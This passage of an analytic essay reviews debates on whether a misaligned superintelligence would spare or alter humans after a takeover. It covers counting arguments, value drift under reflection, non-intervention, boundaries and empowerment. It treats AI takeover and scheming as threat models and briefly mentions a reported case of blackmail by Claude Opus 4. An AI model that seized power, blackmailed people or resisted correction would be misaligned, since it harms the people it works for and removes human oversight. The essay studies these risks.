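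Soares concluded that humans may be kind but aren't pseudokind, because their wish to do right by others is mixed up with a wish to influence how the others turn out. If so, Christiano loses his one example of a pseudokind species. Soares's conclusion seems too strong to draw from the fish and alien examples. Fish have no say in the matter, and teaching aliens about friendship is very different from killing them. One commenter said that he would teach the aliens friendship only if, with the positions reversed, he would be grateful for a similar lesson from them. That helper still interferes, but within a limit set by the beneficiary's point of view. Soares does establish that the budget a person sets aside for others is a poor guide to how much of it will go on what they want.

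### From many bad ways to a likely bad one

Yudkowsky and Soares infer that caring about people in the right way is a small target, which developers are unlikely to hit by rushing to build superintelligence. The list of cases shows many ways to miss, but to conclude that an AI would probably miss, they also need a view about how AI systems acquire their preferences.

Another page of the supplement explains why an AI might not want what its developers trained it to want. An AI that learns to paint a barn red may end up liking red barns, but it could equally end up liking smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks. Most likely it would like a mixture of these. All of these preferences lead to a red barn during training, but they could lead to very different results later. The page compares this to evolution, which selected humans for spreading their genes but left them with other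 interests. In an online poll, the authors offered people the chance to have one of their chromosomes appear in a million children for $1, the genetic equivalent of about 21,700 offspring. Roughly half of more than 1,500 respondents declined, though the authors advise against taking the poll too seriously. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* concludes more generally that minds tend to acquire strange aims when developers grow them instead of designing them piece by piece.

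Critics call this sort of reasoning a counting argument. Its premise is that there are many more bad outcomes than good ones, and its conclusion is that a bad one is likely. But a count gives a probability only when combined with a measure, which is a rule for how much probability each possibility gets. If there are seven bad specifications and one good one, and each is equally likely, the chance of a bad one is seven in eight. But the specifications could be divided differently. The two wish-granting cases could count as one specification, and "the values of the 2020s" could count as ten, one for each year.

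*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with a puzzle known as Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners touching the edge, and someone draws a line across the circle at random. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer is a third if one picks the line's two endpoints at random, a half if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line at right angles through it, and a quarter if one picks the line's midpoint at random from the whole disc. "At random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the line is chosen, and the essay argues that the same is true of an AI's goals.

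A commenter replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any measure not chosen to favour them. The essay's author called this a counting argument about counting arguments, and gave legs as a counterexample. Only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of DNA that would produce something as intelligent as a mouse would produce something with legs, yet evolution produces legs all the time. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a process that regularly produces AIs that don't kill people. The author still thought that counting arguments should carry some weight, but less the further they get from how developers actually train AIs.

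Belrose and Pope (2024) went further in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, citing neural networks that learn to add four-digit numbers from only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Almost every function that fits those 992 examples gets most other sums wrong, so counting functions would lead us to expect the networks to fail on sums they haven't seen. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately made networks that fail in this way, scoring almost perfectly on their training data and no better than chance on new data. These networks were often close to the good ones in the space of possible settings, yet ordinary training still avoided them.

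Belrose and Pope were writing about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to take power. They put the chance that it arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. That figure doesn't apply to pseudokindness, because anyone asking whether a misaligned AI would spare people has already assumed that training went wrong, which makes the general success of training less reassuring than usual. Their logic still applies, though, so a long list of bad specifications doesn't by itself make any of them likely.

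Defenders of counting replied that they had never meant to weight all possibilities equally. Far more settings of a network produce a simple function than a complicated one, so a count weighted by simplicity correctly predicts that networks learn to add. They think it also predicts goals that humans wouldn't like. A sceptic asked what the counting adds if the predictions come from the simplicity weighting. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000, one can be confident that its probability of heads is close to 0.6, even though nearly every possible guess is wrong.

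The sceptic also brought up an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, which seems more relevant than any count. The researchers trained an AI on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to go right rather than to fetch the coin, much as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. But when the researchers moved the coin in just a couple of per cent of the training games, the AI learned to fetch it.

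For pseudokindness, the question is then whether training includes enough cases in which good and bad specifications lead to different behaviour. It includes some, since people ask chatbots for things that would hurt them or others and object to plans they dislike, so training can discourage the crudest kinds of wish-granting. But no one can train a system on what to do with a few million stars and a population that would accept being altered, so training offers the least guidance on the open choices that matter most after a takeover.

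Yudkowsky and Soares agree that training on human writing makes human concepts more likely to play a part in an AI's motives. In *If AIs are trained on human data*, also from the supplement, they compare this to wanting a million monkeys at typewriters to produce all of Shakespeare, then asking for only the first act of *Hamlet*, with the typos corrected. The odds are astronomically better but still hopeless. The analogy is clear, but it only works if the odds started too low for any ordinary improvement to be enough, which their critics deny. Another page, *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, deals more directly with the evidence. It argues that you can't tell from good behaviour in typical cases whether an AI is helpful or has stranger drives that usually lead to helpfulness, and that unusual cases look worrying, such as blackmail by Claude Opus 4,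 an Anthropic model from 2025.

### Whether the caring has to be exactly right

Joe Carlsmith wrote a long reply to the book shortly before he joined Anthropic. He finds it plausible that AI systems will have alien motives, which he calls extremely scary. He also accepts that if an AI optimises the long-term future very hard for slightly wrong values, the result will probably be worth almost nothing to humans. But he thinks the book assumes too readily that an AI's motives must be exactly right. He also thinks much of its case amounts to saying that too many functions fit the training data, an argument that would rule out the good generalisation that machine learning does achieve.

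He asks the reader to imagine one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that matched honesty throughout training. The second AI may still be honest when it matters, because the two concepts may also agree in new cases. People's ideas of honesty also differ a little, yet they still rely on one another. He suggests that small errors in a concept matter less when an agent uses it to rule out actions than when the agent tries to produce as much of something as possible. A program with a somewhat odd idea of what a cat is can still recognise photographs of cats, but if it had to create the most catlike image possible, the result would mostly reflect what is odd about that idea.

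Carlsmith is mainly defending the prospect of AI systems that follow instructions safely, not predicting how a misaligned superintelligence would treat the people it had defeated, but his distinction is still useful here. "Satisfy these people's preferences as fully as a trillionth of my resources allows" is a goal to maximise, and a slight error in it could produce any of the seven futures. "Don't do to these people what they would refuse" works more like a filter, and a rough version might be good enough. Soares tends to describe pseudokindness in the first way and Christiano in the second, which may explain much of their disagreement over how small the target is.

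A filter also has weaknesses, and Carlsmith names two that seem serious for an AI that cares only slightly. An AI that wants a forbidden result may find a way to get it that the filter doesn't cover, such as changing people until they no longer refuse. The filter must also outweigh the AI's other aims, and a trillionth is very little weight if obeying the filter means giving up anything the AI wants.

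He also points out that the usual arguments that slightly wrong values lead to disaster would apply to any two humans, since their values differ too. He grants that an AI would differ from a human far more than humans differ from each other. Still, anyone who finds the conclusion absurd for humans should ask why it would hold for AI, and those who find it convincing should worry about powerful humans as well.

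### Pointing at what people want

Yudkowsky and Soares weaken the argument from the number of open choices in a footnote to *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* They concede that nobody would need to list every human desire and give it a weight. They say it should be possible in principle to build an AI whose goal points at humans and at whatever they are trying to do, or would be trying to do if they were wiser and knew more.

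This matters because an AI with such a goal wouldn't have to get each choice right separately. Suppose there are five choices, each with an independent one-in-four chance of turning out acceptably. The chance that all five do is about one in a thousand. But if a single disposition to follow people's own views settles all five, the chance is how likely the AI is to have that disposition. A commenter made the same point about aliens in 2023, saying that if he cared about their preferences, he could also care about how they would want to reflect on them, since that is another kind of preference. Correlation between a mind's preferences supports Christiano here, though it counted against his argument that a messy mind has many chances to be kind.

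According to the footnote, the AI would still need the right notion of "humanity" and of what humans are "trying to do", so smaller versions of the questions about who counts and which preferences count would remain. The footnote describes present techniques as too coarse to instil such a goal and compares the proposal to alchemy. It places more importance on an AI letting humans correct it when they discover a mistake, and predicts that this will become harder to maintain as AI grows more capable. The footnote accepts that the goal is simpler to describe than a full list of human values, but denies that anyone knows how to aim at it. An AI might acquire a faint version of the goal without anyone aiming for it, which is roughly what Christiano hopes for, but the footnote doesn't estimate how likely that is.

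### Warped people instead of dead ones

Soares began the 2023 exchange expecting the range of possible specifications to be so wide that people would end up dead. He hadn't tried to quantify his confidence and wasn't sure he would put it above 90%. His view shifted a little during the exchange, as he came to think that preferences about existing agents might be a common product of more or less random drives, at least at the level of one part in a thousand. He thought this made it more likely that a misaligned AI would keep existing people alive and warp them in a direction it preferred, or confine them and give them power before they had the wisdom to use it. He said he didn't know what he would eventually conclude.

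Part of the remaining disagreement was about what counts as death. Most people Soares met doubted that a digital copy of their brain would be them. He expected them to call it death if industry destroyed their bodies and an AI later ran the copy, whether in a lovely simulation or an alien zoo. But he was somewhat persuaded that it was misleading to say "everyone dies" without mentioning such possibilities, and he considered adding footnotes about them.

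If people survive in an altered form, Christiano is closer to being right about extinction, but they aren't obviously better off. The commenter who had asked whether a trace of kindness might come with a trace of cruelty thought that, from a purely selfish point of view, they might prefer that a misaligned AI kill everyone rather than do whatever its combined desires led it to do with humanity.

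## The view that such caring would not survive long reflection

Soares thought an AI would probably start with a bad specification. Oliver Habryka accepted that an AI of roughly human ability might start with a good one, but he expected that specification to change as the AI grew more capable and thought harder about its own goals, until its kindness did little for anyone now alive.

### Rough concepts

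In the comments under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Habryka wrote that each word of Christiano's phrase "respecting the preferences of existing weak agents" contains hidden assumptions. He expected "agent", "existing", "weak" and "preferences" to look badly confused to a mind that had found better concepts, so he didn't want to use them to predict what such a mind would do.

Habryka gave rats as one example. He has some instinct to be kind to them, but he admitted that he doesn't really know what it means for a rat to want something. A rat running from a cat wants to escape, in a loose sense, but it is much less clear whether it wants a long life or would like to be cleverer. He thought an AI might find what humans want just as unsettled.

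"Existing" seems more clearly defined, but perhaps only because each person so far has had one body. Habryka compared kindness to the wish for a continuous stream of consciousness with a good past and a good future. He expected that wish to stop making sense once people could copy themselves, change their memories and run slightly altered versions of themselves. If an AI stores a recording of someone's brain and never runs it, it isn't obvious whether that person still exists.

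The problem is general. Peter de Blanc, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), considers agents that plan using a model of the world and have goals that refer to things in that model. If such an agent replaces its model, its old goal may have no clear meaning in the new one, and the agent has to decide what the goal now means before pursuing it.

Habryka thought something similar had already happened with gods. He imagined someone from a pre-modern society who finds it weird that future humans will do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. People who have stopped believing in gods don't feel that they have become harsh or given up part of their values. Habryka still finds the ancient gods "pretty cool", but he doesn't care about them the way he cares about other humans. He expected future humans, and AIs that start out caring about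 others, to look back on many of their earlier concerns in the same way.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. People stopped making sacrifices because they decided that nobody was there to receive them, but an AI that studies humans closely will find that they exist, even if it decides that "preference" is a crude description of what goes on in their brains. Belief in the soul is arguably a closer parallel. Many people once thought that humans matter because they have immortal souls, and most of those who came to believe that humans are made of atoms kept valuing them.

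Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* recommends this second response. It imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake and then learns that heat is only the disordered motion of particles. The species could decide that warmth doesn't exist and despair, or it could decide that the moving particles are warmth and keep valuing it. Arbital argues that the second response should be the default, and applies this to "wanting and helping". Experiments show that people's preferences can be circular, but a helper should look for the most coherent version of those preferences it can find rather than conclude that nobody wants anything.

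This is advice about how to think, though, and a superintelligence might not take it. Arbital concedes that a mind that has dropped all concern for warmth is as consistent as one that values moving particles, so a confused mind can't choose between them just by trying to be consistent. In a harder case it describes, the species has been using one word for the heat of a fire and the heat of a chilli pepper. "Preference" could likewise turn out to cover both passing urges and settled judgements, and an AI that distinguished them would have to decide which to go on caring about. Habryka's prediction that different minds would decide this differently seems more plausible than the suggestion that they would lose interest in the whole subject.

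### Why minds might diverge

Habryka expected reflection to be chaotic, with a mind's conclusions depending on its starting assumptions about ethics, its culture and its surroundings. He thought the concept of kindness could break down in thousands of ways, maybe millions. He had little idea where his own thinking would end up, and he took this as evidence that other minds would end up elsewhere. He wouldn't have been surprised to reject other humans' conclusions. Carlsmith has described a similar momentum in thinking about AI risk, towards distrusting more and more agents, including humans, to reshape the universe according to the values they would hold on reflection.

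In *Value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes one way this divergence could happen. He uses the term for the process by which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. His clearest example is utilitarians, who start with much the same moral intuitions as everyone else but come to care mainly about maximising welfare. That goal accounts for many of those intuitions and overrides others. An agent doing this has to trade off simplicity against preserving its existing values and goals, which Ngo calls conservatism. Two agents that start with identical values could therefore end up with very different ones if one cared more about simplicity.

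Ngo suggests that an AI that values human morality and coordination with other AIs might systematise these into "benevolence towards other agents", which would give humans no special place. But he doesn't assume that an AI would go to extremes. People seldom feel the need to systematise their taste in food, for example. He expects early AIs with general intelligence to be, if anything, more conservative than humans, because human brains are much more limited in size and data than artificial networks, so an AI would have less need to simplify.

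### Existing people and possible ones

Habryka's most definite prediction was about the word "existing". He thought it more likely than not that, on reflection, he would not favor the beings that happened to be alive in 2022 over beings that could have been alive and seemed "cooler" to him. He thought this would be kinder by his own standards.

This could end badly for humans. Suppose an AI's budget for kindness would support ten billion people in comfort, or a trillion simpler minds that are just as happy. If already existing gives the people no claim to the budget, an AI that counts every happy mind equally will choose the trillion. It could do so without being cruel or indifferent, and without reducing its budget for kindness.

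An AI might also keep its concern for humans but direct it at an ideal version of them. Habryka called this ideal a "superstimuli-human", after the exaggerated stimuli that can attract an animal more strongly than the real thing. He gave the example, which he stressed was very speculative, of an AI trained on text whose ideal is a mind much better than any person at producing internet text. He argued that an AI could find such beings more worthy of kindness than actual people, though he would hardly call them human.

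Christiano replied that if this was the argument, it was really a claim about what humans would do after long reflection, not about AI, and he didn't believe it. He doubted that humanity would eliminate 99% of its kindness to existing beings, and he thought an ordinary person would doubt it too. He described what Habryka expected as utilitarian, or more charitably as "impartial". Giving creatures that don't exist yet the same weight as those that do is characteristic of utilitarians and very rare among other people, and so is being unwilling to spare even a trillionth of one's resources for the creatures already here.

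Habryka disliked the label. He meant that a mind's idea of kindness would change, as people's ideas about gods had, not that the mind would sacrifice kindness to a greater total of welfare. But Christiano seems right about this change. A mind can understand physics perfectly and still know which people exist. To deny them special standing, it must also think that already existing shouldn't count for anything. Most people don't share that moral opinion, and a father who refuses to exchange his daughter for a happier child doesn't do so because he misunderstands what children are.

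Another commenter pointed out that Christiano's definition already excludes new beings, but a definition doesn't show that an AI would keep caring that way.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, understood Habryka to predict that most humans, after enough thought, would prefer to use humanity's resources for something other than keeping people alive, even people who wanted to live. He found this implausible. He could imagine letting spare copies of himself "wink out" to free resources for better things, partly because he would already accept that now. But he thought he would probably keep alive anyone who preferred not to cease to exist, and he expected many or most humans and aliens to do the same, whether or not they gained anything in return. He also thought that many of them would make deals or binding commitments before they reflected. He considered this probably unwise, but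 it meant that preferences that wouldn't survive reflection could still have a large influence.

Habryka answered that Greenblatt was still relying on a "conventional notion of preferences", which Habryka didn't consider well defined. This objection works better against detailed plans for people's welfare than against leaving them alive, which they would want on most readings of their preferences. But Greenblatt and Habryka were both guessing at the outcome of reflection they hadn't done, and they guessed opposite outcomes.

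Ngo says that values sometimes become narrower, as when someone who cares about friendship in general comes to care mainly about a few particular friends. An AI that began by caring about weak agents in general might likewise become attached to the humans it had dealt with, which would support Greenblatt's view. Nobody in the exchange offered a way to tell whether the tendency to broaden or to narrow would be stronger.

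### Taking niceness apart

The commenter who had imagined an AI filling the universe with moments of frozen bliss, apparently Thane Ruthenis, replied in the 2024 thread that reprinted the exchange. He agreed that an AI might well learn the human concept of niceness and come to value it. But niceness is made up of simpler concepts, and he expected an AI that reflected on its values to break it down into them. The AI could then combine some of these with other things it cared about to form a new concept that satisfied it at least as well and was worth nothing to humans.

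Habryka's AI gives up its old concept because it decides the concept is confused, whereas Ruthenis's AI might see nothing wrong with the old concept and simply like the new one better. Ruthenis thought animal lovers with enough power would do something similar. They might make dogs prettier, more obedient and less messy, and some would be happy to replace animals with robots that were easy to reprogram. Each change would please them, and by the end there might be no actual animals left.

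He also didn't think it would help much if the AI treated niceness as a rule of conduct, because it could bring about a world with no humans without ever being mean to anyone, much as humans have wiped out animals as a side effect of other activities.

His answer also explains why people treat their friends better than this. He thought that a Stone Age or medieval person with the powers of a superintelligence would probably make their loved ones miserable, however sincere their love, because they would lack later insights into psychology and moral philosophy. Modern people care for one another better because generations of people who were cared for badly objected, and scientists and philosophers learned from their objections. These people also had enough power to make their carers listen.

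People also push back against AI systems, though less thoroughly. Users complain, and developers retrain models that annoy or harm them. But this works only while the AI needs people's approval or can't avoid their corrections. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares describes a more hopeful argument that genuine caring is an advantage because people can tell who really cares about them. This too assumes that people can refuse to deal with those who don't care about them, which they couldn't do after a takeover.

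The explanation also fits some familiar kinds of care poorly. Babies can't bargain with their parents, and cows have never forced anyone to treat them better, yet some people try hard to find out what is good for them. Ruthenis could reply that babies grow up and complain, and that people's treatment of cows gives little reason for confidence. But pressure from recipients can't be the only thing that improves care, because people have improved their treatment of animals that had no power over them.

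One reader hoped that caring about a friend might have a simple form that an AI could learn, in which one person's goals refer to the other's. Another replied that human friendship is more complicated, because it usually ends after a betrayal and involves judging how useful the other person is as an ally. An AI with the simpler, more reliable kind of care might be much better for people, but then human friendship would not be evidence that such care arises naturally.

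### Whether a kind mind would allow it

A commenter on Soares's post, apparently Ngo, argued that a mind won't put itself through a process if it can predict that the result will horrify it, so an AI that feels anything like kindness when it starts to improve itself will try to end up recognisably kind. He also saw no good argument for being very confident that an AI would have no kindness at all when it starts.

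The reply depends on the mind foreseeing the result. If each revision preserves 99% of what mattered in the version before, only about 37% is left after a hundred revisions, and less than 1% after five hundred. A mind could avoid this by comparing every revision with its original values, not just with the latest version, but only if it thought the comparison worth making from the start.

It would also have to do its thinking in time. Ngo suggests in *Value systematization* that an AI might not systematise its values until it meets a new kind of situation. He compares such an AI to a politician who promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning. An AI might work out what it wanted to do with humanity only once it could do anything it liked.

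A small amount of kindness is also harder to preserve than a large amount, because it has less influence on how an AI revises its values. If kindness is a trillionth of what an AI cares about, its other values will largely determine those revisions, and they may give it no reason to protect the kindness. They may give it no reason to remove the kindness either, so the AI might leave it in place. But an AI that prefers tidy values would have a reason to drop it.

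Habryka replied that Ngo had misunderstood him. He expected the AI's reflection to horrify him, because the AI wouldn't share his assumptions about ethics or his views about how to reflect. He didn't expect the AI to be horrified by its own reflection, or himself by his. He thought people were commonly horrified by each other's reflection in this way. Many members of effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible, sincerely hold that only pleasure and suffering matter in the end. Habryka found the reasoning that led them there deeply horrifying, but they evidently hadn't.

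This is a good answer to the claim that steering makes people safe, since an AI steers by its own idea of kindness. The answer is weaker if the AI starts out with an idea close to the human one, as Habryka had allowed it might. In that case, the first steps that would horrify people should also horrify the AI, so his argument requires their judgments to diverge while each step still seems fine to the AI. His example of utilitarianism shows that this can happen between humans, but utilitarianism is a minority view, and Ngo thinks it appeals mainly to people who care far more about simplicity than about keeping their existing values.

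### Whether anyone is maximising kindness

Habryka said he didn't expect kindness to withstand "cosmic levels of optimization pressure". Another commenter, apparently Alex Turner, asked where this pressure would come from. Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks of a mind's values as many influences on its decisions, each active only in some situations. On this view, the values do the optimising, so nothing in the mind is searching for whatever would set off its kindness most strongly. The commenter wrote, "A nice person isn't being maximally nice, nor do they wish to be".

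Turner has illustrated the idea with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could somehow make him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, or make him care about working hard. In the first case, he has a reason to look for ways to fool her, and the cleverer he is, the better he will be at it. In the second, he has no reason to fool himself, because he would then get less work done. An AI that cares about people getting what they want is like the boy who cares about working hard. It wouldn't look for some strange object that satisfied its concept of a happy person better than any person could, because it would know that this didn't help anybody.

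If Turner is right, an AI is less likely to seek out Habryka's ideal human for the sake of kindness. Ruthenis's worry is harder to answer this way, because his AI prefers a version of niceness that better suits its other wants, rather than being deceived by a false one. The commenter thought that an AI's respect for weak agents could help guide how its values and concepts changed, but agreed that strong optimisation of those concepts later on was a concern. Vladimir Nesov doubted that pseudokindness should be defined in terms of optimising preferences, and suggested starting from leaving weaker beings alone.

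### What nobody has observed

Habryka's emphasis on chaos makes it hard for him to be confident about the outcome. If a mind's reflection could end in any of a million places, some of them will presumably be good for people, and he has to show that these are rare. He argued that the space of ways to care about others is "deep and wide", and that caring in a way you don't endorse "doesn't actually get you anything". This is a persuasive reason to think that people are unlikely to get a future they would fully approve of, but a mind could have a very odd idea of kindness and still not kill anybody.

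His critics also have to show that an AI would start with a recognisable kind of kindness, give it enough weight to influence later changes, and notice when it is drifting. Ngo's expectation that AIs will be conservative would help, but it rests on a general comparison between brains and artificial networks.

Most of the evidence in the exchange came from people's guesses about what they would think if they reflected for much longer. No human has reflected for more than one lifetime, or with the ability to rewrite their own mind. Moral change over centuries is the closest test, but it happened mostly as new people replaced old ones, so it shows little about what a single mind would do to its own values. It is also hard to judge whether earlier people would have endorsed the changes on reflection. An ancient Egyptian would probably be appalled that nobody worships Ra any more. We may think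 he would agree with us if he knew what we know, but we would think that whether or not it was true.

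## The view that weaker beings should be left alone

Christiano, Soares and Habryka mostly argued about how an AI would satisfy people's preferences. In a comment on their dispute, Vladimir Nesov wrote that the first rough approximation to pseudokindness is strict nonintervention, which means letting a being and its surroundings develop without outside influence. He thought preferences were the wrong place to start. He pictured the being and its surroundings as a single closed computation that the stronger agent gives some computing power and allows to run indefinitely.

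Nesov thought that talk of preferences encourages a helper to look for ways to intervene, because a helper that aims to satisfy preferences will see every unsatisfied one as a missed opportunity. He wanted to ask instead how a stronger agent can offer weaker ones acceptable options without manipulating them. One could still describe an agent that leaves others alone as having preferences, but those preferences would look strange, since the agent would pass up easy improvements that the others might have enjoyed.

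Leaving weaker beings alone avoids much of the trouble of specifying what they want. An AI that leaves a smoker alone never has to decide whether his wish to quit or his daily smoking shows what he really wants. It also doesn't have to choose between the values of the 2020s and later ones, because people's values change through their own lives and arguments. If the residents of a valley disagree about a festival, they settle it themselves. Several of the bad futures that Yudkowsky and Soares describe can't happen, because those futures require an AI that grants wishes, governs people or steers their development.

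Leaving people alone would still take some effort. An AI dismantling the solar system would have to keep people warm and fed with sunlight or a substitute, keep other AIs away from them, and decide how many resources to set aside for them.

### A comfortable sliver of the universe

Nesov's later argument, in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, is less strict. He expects AIs with even a slight regard for humanity to keep it alive and well on a tiny share of the universe. Similarly, he argues, people probably wouldn't let an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out or suffer if protecting it took almost no resources and was completely safe. He thinks training on human writing might give AIs about that much regard for us. He doesn't consider factory farming a counterexample, because chickens suffer when people want something from them, whereas a technologically mature AI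 would have no use for humans and so no reason to make their lives worse.

Nesov also suggests that a superintelligence could reshape the world thoroughly and still have non-coercion as one of its aims. Existing things would then keep some autonomy because they already existed, even if the AI could replace them with something better. Habryka expected a reflective mind to drop this favouritism. Nesov shows that a very capable optimiser could consistently have it, but not that a reflective mind would keep it.

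Nesov points out that people obey the laws of physics in every detail, yet physics doesn't coerce anyone. He takes this to show that weaker minds could still make their own decisions in a world that a superintelligence had optimised. The comparison is limited because physics has no aims. An AI that designs someone's surroundings has to pick one of many possible versions, and it may be able to predict what the person would choose in each.

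By this stage Nesov is describing something more like a well-run reserve than a closed computation. He assumes that humanity will live under superintelligent governance whatever happens, and that the AI will avoid solving so many problems that people have no worthwhile challenges left. Humanity's lasting loss is in resources. With so little matter, nobody could grow to rival the strongest AIs, and in the very distant future, when energy runs short everywhere, a small allotment would support fewer people for less time.

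One commenter thought this outcome depended on a fragile balance, because people would die out if the AIs valued them slightly less and would have a real share of power if the AIs valued them slightly more. Nesov accepted that his argument had to assume some minimal alignment. He also accepted that a stingy superintelligence might let everyone die and later restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs posing as the first human society. This would preserve what he calls the future of humanity, but it would not help the people who died, whose preferences pseudokindness is supposed to respect.

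### Where a being ends

An AI that leaves people alone has to know what counts as interfering with them. Nesov thought this required a theory of boundaries, which would say what kinds of surroundings a being can safely be in contact with. Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, had tried to supply one. His *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) divides the world into a living system's interior, or viscera (*V*), its environment (*E*) and the boundary between them. The boundary has a passive part (*P*), through which the environment affects the system, and an active part (*A*), through which the system affects the environment. In a person, these are roughly perception and action.

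Critch measures leaks with mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces one's uncertainty about another. Infiltration is

*I*(*V*′, *A*′; *E* | *V*, *A*, *P*),

where the primes mark the next moment. It is the amount that the environment tells us about what the system will be like and do next, beyond what we could already tell from the system itself, including its perceptions. An average or maximum over time gives a total. Exfiltration is the corresponding leak outwards, and a perfect boundary has neither. Critch adds that a living system makes decisions that keep this whole arrangement going.

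The formula deliberately leaves out anything that arrives through perception. A bullet would count as infiltration, but a lie needn't, because a person hears it like any other remark. Critch does want manipulation to count, and in a passage that *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) reprints, he says that an AI violates a person's boundary if it interferes with their perceptions in a way that diminishes their autonomy. But infiltration alone can't distinguish a lie from useful news, and Nesov would need that distinction to rule out manipulation and still allow offers.

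Some boundary crossings are harmless. Critch imagines two single-celled organisms, Alex and Bailey, that open up to exchange DNA. If each opens through its own decision-making, neither has violated the other. But cells also let in some viruses, and a reader in another discussion asked how a virus differs from a nutrient if we can't mention preferences. Critch's definition suggests that they differ because nutrients help the cell keep making decisions and a virus stops it. This answer works less well for people. Force-feeding a hunger striker keeps him alive by overriding his decision, and we can't judge whether that helps him without asking what he wants.

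Critch thinks boundaries are more fundamental than preferences, and that very different minds might come to respect them because causation and information mean much the same to everyone. He calls this speculation, though he suspects there is a theorem behind it. If he is right, pseudokindness might be a less arbitrary thing for an AI to care about than Soares supposes. But Critch is thinking of living systems that gain from coordinating, and people might have nothing to offer a superintelligence after a takeover.

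It is also unclear how much a person's boundary should include. *agent membranes and formalizing safety* discusses someone who destroys all your food without touching your body, and someone who encases your house in concrete while you are inside. Destroying your food violates your boundary if it includes your property, but if it stops at your skin, an AI could take the sun without violating it.

### Options in place of preferences

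Another way to avoid choosing among preferences is to give people more options and let them decide what to do with them. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain the usual measure with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, because it lets them do more. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect what it will later sense:

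empowerment = max *I*(*A*; *S*),

where *A* is now a sequence of actions, *S* is the later state, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Engineers call this maximum a channel capacity, the most information that a channel can reliably carry. In a world without chance, it is simply the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach.

Suppose a woman stands in the middle square of a three-by-three room. A door in the middle of one wall leads to a second room of the same size. At each step she can move one square in any of the four directions or stay where she is. If the door is locked, she can reach nine squares in five steps, so her empowerment is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. If it is unlocked, she can reach all eighteen, and her empowerment is about 4.17 bits, exactly one bit more because the number of squares has doubled. Over a single step,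 she can reach only five squares whether or not the door is locked, so anyone using this measure has to choose how many steps ahead to look.

An assistant that maximised her empowerment would unlock the door without asking whether she wanted to go through it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes several assistants that researchers have built along these lines, including one by Franzmeyer and colleagues that increases the number of choices open to another agent. The paper's own experiments used simulated grids of 25 squares, where a user and a bystander walked to goals that moved each time they reached them. The assistant could move boxes out of the way. It never learned the user's goals, and its reward was an estimate of how much the user's next three actions would affect the future. It learned to help the user, but often in ways that left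 the bystander worse off.

Compared with an assistant that acted at random, the assistant that ignored the user's goal reduced the bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what it could do. Assistants that tried to infer the goal did so in 49% to 96% of layouts, with the highest figure for those that could freeze the bystander for three steps. So ignoring goals was, if anything, safer for bystanders than inferring them. But in one layout the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant that ignored goals learned to leave the box there because moving it did nothing for the user.

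Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. The researchers weighted the two people equally, but they note that nothing determines the right weights. A superintelligence looking after billions of people would face the same problem on a larger scale, since many things one person could do would take options away from someone else.

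Empowerment can also count options that are no use to the person. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two interfaces that an assistant might give someone with four possible goals. One has seven switches that do nothing useful. The person can flip one switch or none at each of three steps, which makes 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The other interface lets the person reach one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or none, which makes only 13 histories, or about 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment will therefore choose the useless switches.

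The obvious fix is to count only the options that matter to people. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues discuss one such measure, based on how likely a person would be to achieve each goal they might have. But someone has to supply the list of goals, and the researchers warn that an AI maximising such a measure could manipulate the choice of list. Even a good list wouldn't suit everybody. A man who promises to stay at home with his dying father gives up options on purpose, and an assistant that keeps finding him ways out of the promise has misunderstood his choice.

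### What leaving people alone would allow

In his original comment, Nesov acknowledged the most serious danger of nonintervention, which is that a world protected from outside influence can still ruin itself. He gave the present risk from AI as an example, since it arose on Earth. An AI that sealed off the Earth and stopped paying attention might leave people to build another superintelligence, or to fall under a permanent dictator, as in the simulated world that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

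Whether the AI may stop the dictator depends on where it draws the boundary. If the boundary surrounds humanity as a whole, his prisons are an internal matter. If each person has a boundary, he violates millions of them, and an AI that protects boundaries has to act as a world police force. The AI safety researcher davidad prefers something like the second option, and has proposed that AI should "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". A commenter on the *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* wondered whether one should sometimes violate a boundary to reduce the total number of violations, then noticed that this was getting close to utilitarianism, which he found "gross".

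Davidad accepts that his proposal would leave some suffering untreated. It would protect people from violence and pandemics, but probably not from cancer, which develops inside the boundary. A patient dying of a tumour that the AI could cure with almost no effort might not see why it matters where the disease develops. The AI could offer the cure and let each person decide, as Nesov's remark about acceptable options suggests. But even an optional cure changes the world for those who refuse it. If most people stopped ageing, the few who declined would live in a society very different from the one they had hoped to preserve, and the AI would have known this when it made the offer.

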